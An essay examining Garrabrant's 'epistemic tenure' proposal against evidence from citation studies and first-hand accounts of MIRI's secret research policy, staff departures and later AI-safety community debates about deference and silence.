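Peers may also be less hostile to unusual work than Garrabrant feared. *Is novel research worth doing?* analysed peer review at 49 journals and found no strong link between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, where there was some link, reviewers favoured papers that were both novel and conventional. This counts slightly against Garrabrant, but the study covers only work that researchers were willing to submit. It would miss any stranger papers that fear had stopped them from writing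 or even thinking of.

Attention to established people can also reduce the attention others get. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, some of which showed reviewers the authors' names. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers at conferences that showed names. Those conferences may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Garrabrant's own concern that time spent on Bob leaves less for someone with a better idea.

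### How often success repeats

One commenter objected that Bob has probably already done his best work. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined thousands of careers in seven disciplines and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence they published. Most scientists published it in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they published more papers then. The papers after it were cited about as often, on average, as the ones before it, so success seemed neither to harm nor to improve their later work.

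This doesn't give Bob an even chance of surpassing the idea that made him famous, since people usually become famous for unusually good work. A better guide to his chances is how much one success reveals about a person. Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations as luck multiplied by a personal factor, Q, which stays constant throughout a career. They estimate that Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation in impact between papers, measured on a logarithmic scale, and luck for the rest.

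If a scientist's only known paper receives ten times as many citations as a typical paper, those estimates imply that the next should receive about one and a half times as many as a typical paper. If ten papers have each done that well, the next should receive about five times as many. The commenter was therefore right that one success is weak evidence, and it is weaker still if people have heard only of Bob's best paper. But a long record is much stronger evidence, and it supports giving Bob more attention if he has been right repeatedly.

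It is less certain that Q measures ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, and argues that this could also explain why some people have many highly cited papers. The experiment with Smith's paper suggests that readers may also treat later work more kindly because of the author's name. Either explanation would weaken the case for using past citations to predict the quality of future ideas.

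A scientist's most-cited papers also tend to come close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and found that each scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance. They fitted a model in which a person's work improves for a while and then returns to roughly its earlier level. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such streak, typically lasting around 3.7 years, and 68% of those had only one.

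This gives the critics a reason to let Bob's protection expire, since it may otherwise outlast his best period by decades. It also gives Garrabrant a reason not to withdraw it too soon, because a thinker who has just had one excellent idea is more likely than usual to have another. But Liu and colleagues could identify streaks only in retrospect, using citations counted ten years after publication. Bob's listeners would have to decide during the streak, or just after it, whether to keep protecting him.

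The commenter complained partly about thinkers who leave their own subject, and on this point the evidence supports the critics. Musser reports an analysis of 26 million papers in which just over 7% of papers by people established in a discipline reached the top 5% for citations, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers to it. The further researchers moved from their usual field, the worse their papers did. Smaller moves may be safer, since Tripodi and colleagues found that when academics took up a new topic after tenure, their papers on it were more likely to be hits than those that continued the old one. Dagon's advice to work out which subjects Bob is bad at therefore seems sound, as long as listeners don't assume he is bad at every subject he has just taken up.

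## First-hand accounts from alignment research

Garrabrant and one of his readers described their own thinking in the comments on *Epistemic Tenure*. Such accounts are useful because researchers who study careers cannot count the ideas a scientist never had.

### What Garrabrant noticed in himself

One commenter imagined being Bob and was fairly confident that a bad reception would not reduce their ability to have ideas. They would just want people to be honest with them and give each idea as much attention as those people thought it deserved. Garrabrant replied that he worried about everyone, including people who didn't think a bad reception affected them, because the effect could be invisible.

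Garrabrant had recently noticed that he found it harder to start a post when he intuitively expected some people to dislike it, even if he thought it worth writing. This had happened with "How the MtG Color Wheel Explains AI Safety", which organises approaches to AI safety using the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He had few examples and acknowledged that the connection might be a coincidence. It scared him that he had taken so long to notice it.

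When someone asked whether his intuition about that post had been right, he said he thought it had been wrong. He believed that posting a technical idea people think is bad does so little harm that he could ignore it, apart from the effect on his own state of mind. He still planned to follow his intuition, because overriding it might do damage internally. The questioner had similarly suggested that authors who force themselves to publish when they expect hostility may be more likely to carry the fear back into their thinking.

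Garrabrant hesitated even though he believed that a bad idea would do him little harm, which complicates the case for epistemic tenure. If people's fear depends so little on the actual consequences, a new norm might not make them much bolder. A defender could answer that people need to see the norm working before their intuitions adjust.

His report is also about struggling to start writing a post he already had the idea for, which is closer to hiding an idea than to never having one. It suggests that expected disapproval can affect someone's work for a long time before they notice. Neither his report nor the commenter's confidence can show whether any ideas went missing. The commenter accepted this, saying they had ideas for improvements at work even without encouragement but might have more with it.

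Garrabrant also described being asked, months earlier, to explain how embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, fits in with the rest of AI safety. He had answered that he didn't want to force himself to argue publicly for or against the usefulness of agent foundations. He thought people were especially prone to rationalisation when deciding what to research, and he didn't want concern about what he would be allowed to work on to put pressure on his thinking. This precaution makes sense for him, since someone who has publicly defended a research programme has a position to protect. But it deprives funders and newcomers of the reasoning of someone unusually well placed to judge the field.

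### Research behind closed doors

A better test would change who will hear people's ideas and see whether the ideas change. MIRI had already tried this informally. MIRI's *2018 Update*, published that November, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Garrabrant's post, published three months later, doesn't mention the policy, and there is no evidence that either influenced the other.

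MIRI adopted the policy partly for security. It was working on what it called deconfusion, which means making concepts such as "optimization" clear enough to reason about without talking nonsense, and it could not predict what else the results might be good for. MIRI said they might be like interval arithmetic, which computes upper and lower bounds in place of a single number and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, it should publish them widely. But if they were more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, publishing them could help people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

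The other main reason was freedom to think. MIRI reported that many of its researchers flinched away from insights if they had not yet considered whether these could be dangerous, which took a lot of effort. It had set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that ideas would not be shared outside without a lengthy process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. MIRI suspected that the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the deep ones it was looking for, and it did not want them to have "walls within their own heads".

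These reports are the closest thing to direct evidence for Garrabrant's back-propagation argument, which holds that restrictions on what people can say affect what they think. However, the researchers mainly feared causing harm, while Bob fears looking foolish. MIRI did mention a problem closer to Bob's, the mental effort people spend on how their research will look to others. It said this effort was hard to appreciate without spending an extended period in a closed room, but it did not treat the focus gained by avoiding it as a major reason for the policy.

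The evidence is also informal. The researchers knew what the closed rooms were for, and people can brainstorm more widely without having better ideas. Retreats also change more than who is listening. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI supposed that much of the energy of small research retreats came from their novelty and limited length.

Under epistemic tenure, Bob keeps his audience and the audience is asked to judge him less harshly, while nondisclosure removes the audience along with any corrections it might have offered. Nondisclosure takes up none of the public's attention and doesn't require strangers to keep a promise. It also partly answers the commenter who did not see how criticism could improve Bob's filtering without reducing his generation of ideas, because it lets filtering happen later. MIRI's researchers could share an insight with colleagues first, and someone would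 decide later whether it was safe to publish. Only the judgement about safety is postponed, though, since colleagues can still judge an idea's quality as soon as they hear it.

MIRI expected that under the policy it would get less feedback from outside researchers, have fewer chances to find and assess recruits, contribute less to other people's work and find it harder to raise money. It thought these drawbacks would be substantial but that its research would still go faster overall.

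In December 2020 Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a cause, but because of it few outsiders could help work out why the research had failed.

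In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agent foundations team, gave his impression that secretive research goes significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret work would affect the world. MIRI always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what. He still thought some work should be secret, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities, but he hoped to publish more and to open more of his research calls to the public. His impression contradicts MIRI's forecast, and neither is based on a comparison of similar public and private projects.

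### Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that she had done some of her best research there, including work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. But she wrote that MIRI became very secretive, and that she learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects. By her account, researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone might then have to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work.

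Taylor also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon human-level AI would probably arrive. She recalled that people tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from writing a blog post with her own estimate, saying that a real conversation about the topic would make AI come sooner. Someone in the wider community told her that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. This was a demand for deference, since the only reason given to expect AI soon was that Yudkowsky did. Taylor later added a note saying that Yudkowsky himself would strongly disagree with this reasoning.

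A former colleague whose time at MIRI almost entirely overlapped with Taylor's confirmed parts of her account. The colleague agreed that the leaders had come to expect AI sooner and had repeatedly tried to persuade researchers of this, but saw nothing sinister in it, because the leaders sincerely believed it and the team would do better if everyone took it seriously. The colleague also remembered some secrecy, but no rule against knowing broadly what other people were working on, and said this memory might be faulty. Soares replied that the colleague's account roughly matched his own memory. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misunderstood some of their conversations.

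Memories from several years later aren't enough to establish how strict the secrecy was. But even the milder version shows that closed research protects people from outsiders' judgement but not from their colleagues'. A researcher who disagrees with the leaders of a closed group also has fewer other people to try the argument on. Taylor's disagreements were mainly about forecasts and security policy, though, so they reveal little about whether MIRI's researchers felt free to propose strange technical ideas to each other.

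One part of Taylor's account supports Garrabrant's demand that protection be public. She had said little in public about her time at MIRI, largely because she was afraid. She found it easier to write after someone else published an account of another organisation, Leverage Research, and LessWrong's users generally received it well. Garrabrant would expect people to be more willing to speak after seeing others treated well, although Taylor already knew what she wanted to say.

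Soares worried that if he disputed Taylor's account, people would conclude that they couldn't criticise a former employer without the employer arguing back. He replied anyway, praising her research, correcting a few points and explaining his hesitation. Taylor thanked him for considering that risk, and wrote that she felt better about the situation because he had said he was sorry about her experience. This is one friendly exchange between former colleagues, but it suggests that people can disagree in public without making the speaker regret having spoken.

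### What became of the agent foundations team

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the agent foundations team that left MIRI in 2024. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" when announcing the departure. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against both. Their pessimism went beyond this team's research, as MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had already reported growing doubt that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time.

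The team therefore kept MIRI's respect but lost its funding, which epistemic tenure would not have protected. Garrabrant had wanted to keep his thinking about research priorities separate from what he was allowed to work on, and the closure shows how closely an employer can link the two.

In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one person described drafting an open letter against the decision, then changing their mind after talking to the team. They concluded that the researchers would be better off with their own institution, where they could set their own agendas and raise their own money. But when a new group called AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, it received relatively little, and it still looked as though people would have to apply separately.

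Demski wrote that MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that he had later spent time applying for grants and jobs. He planned to continue with agent foundations. He invited readers to fund him directly, because he would rather be supported by people who already valued his work than regularly justify it in grant applications.

Garrabrant continued to publish unusual work while he was at MIRI. MIRI counted his Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, among its most interesting public research of 2020. In late 2022 he posted two series on LessWrong, one on voting theory and one on "geometric rationality", an alternative to the standard theory of rational choice. As of April 2025, his newest post there was a question about utility functions from April 2023, and there are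 many possible reasons for the gap since then. The range of topics suggests that he did not confine himself to safe extensions of earlier successes, but it doesn't show what he might have written otherwise.

### Silence and deference in 2025 and 2026

More recently, a MIRI employee asked donors to give the institute something like epistemic tenure. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader had asked for a concrete list of the institute's outputs and budget over several years. The employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI wanted to try various weird projects, each with a small chance of success, "without exhaustive justification of each one", and that donors should expect many failures and an occasional big success. The reader answered that other organisations with flexible plans still explain which projects succeeded, which failed and what this implies about future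 ones.

The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI, and said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This is one insider's judgement of MIRI's record, but it shows how a community could hold Bob to account without demanding that every idea succeed. It could let him choose his bets and ask every few years how they had turned out.

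The same employee, defending Yudkowsky's views in that discussion, described him and other senior researchers as "above my intellectual pay grade". This could reflect deference within MIRI, or just be a warning that the employee could not speak for them. The employee did give reasons, and advised readers who defer at all to look at the balance of expert opinion.

Junior researchers may have more to fear from looking foolish than Bob does, because they have less standing. In *“Prestige Tax”*, James-Hartree (2026) proposed an anonymous survey asking junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations what they keep to themselves, why, and how much this matters. James-Hartree is concerned that people will hide confusion or disagreement when talking to someone whose papers they studied at university. The April 2026 post cites research from other workplaces, including a 2003 study in which 85%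 of employees reportedly withheld important information from supervisors, but has no results from AI safety.

The survey could exaggerate the problem. Its invitation describes silence as a likely "significant information bottleneck", so people who have felt silenced may be more likely to respond.

In June 2026, *Sequent scale and automation* announced the launch of Resolution, a nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments. The AI researcher Richard Ngo says that he accepted a job there in agent foundations, and that Resolution then withdrew the offer because it feared his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. Ngo wrote that he would not become less vocal, but that such decisions make it harder for younger and less wealthy researchers to pursue the truth wherever it leads. His case is weak evidence about how Resolution would treat someone like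 Bob, because it concerned controversial political views, which can affect colleagues in ways that a mistaken technical idea does not.

Ngo also criticised himself for accepting the offer without thinking carefully enough about how joining might be bad, even though he had often discussed in the abstract how incentives and power distort reasoning. He thought that people in the rationalist and effective altruist communities (the circles around LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum) tend to avoid thinking about how this affects their own reasoning. He reached these views only after losing the job, which may have influenced them. If he is right, a person can know about a distortion and still not notice it in time, although the pressure on him came from an attractive job, not from fear of losing respect.
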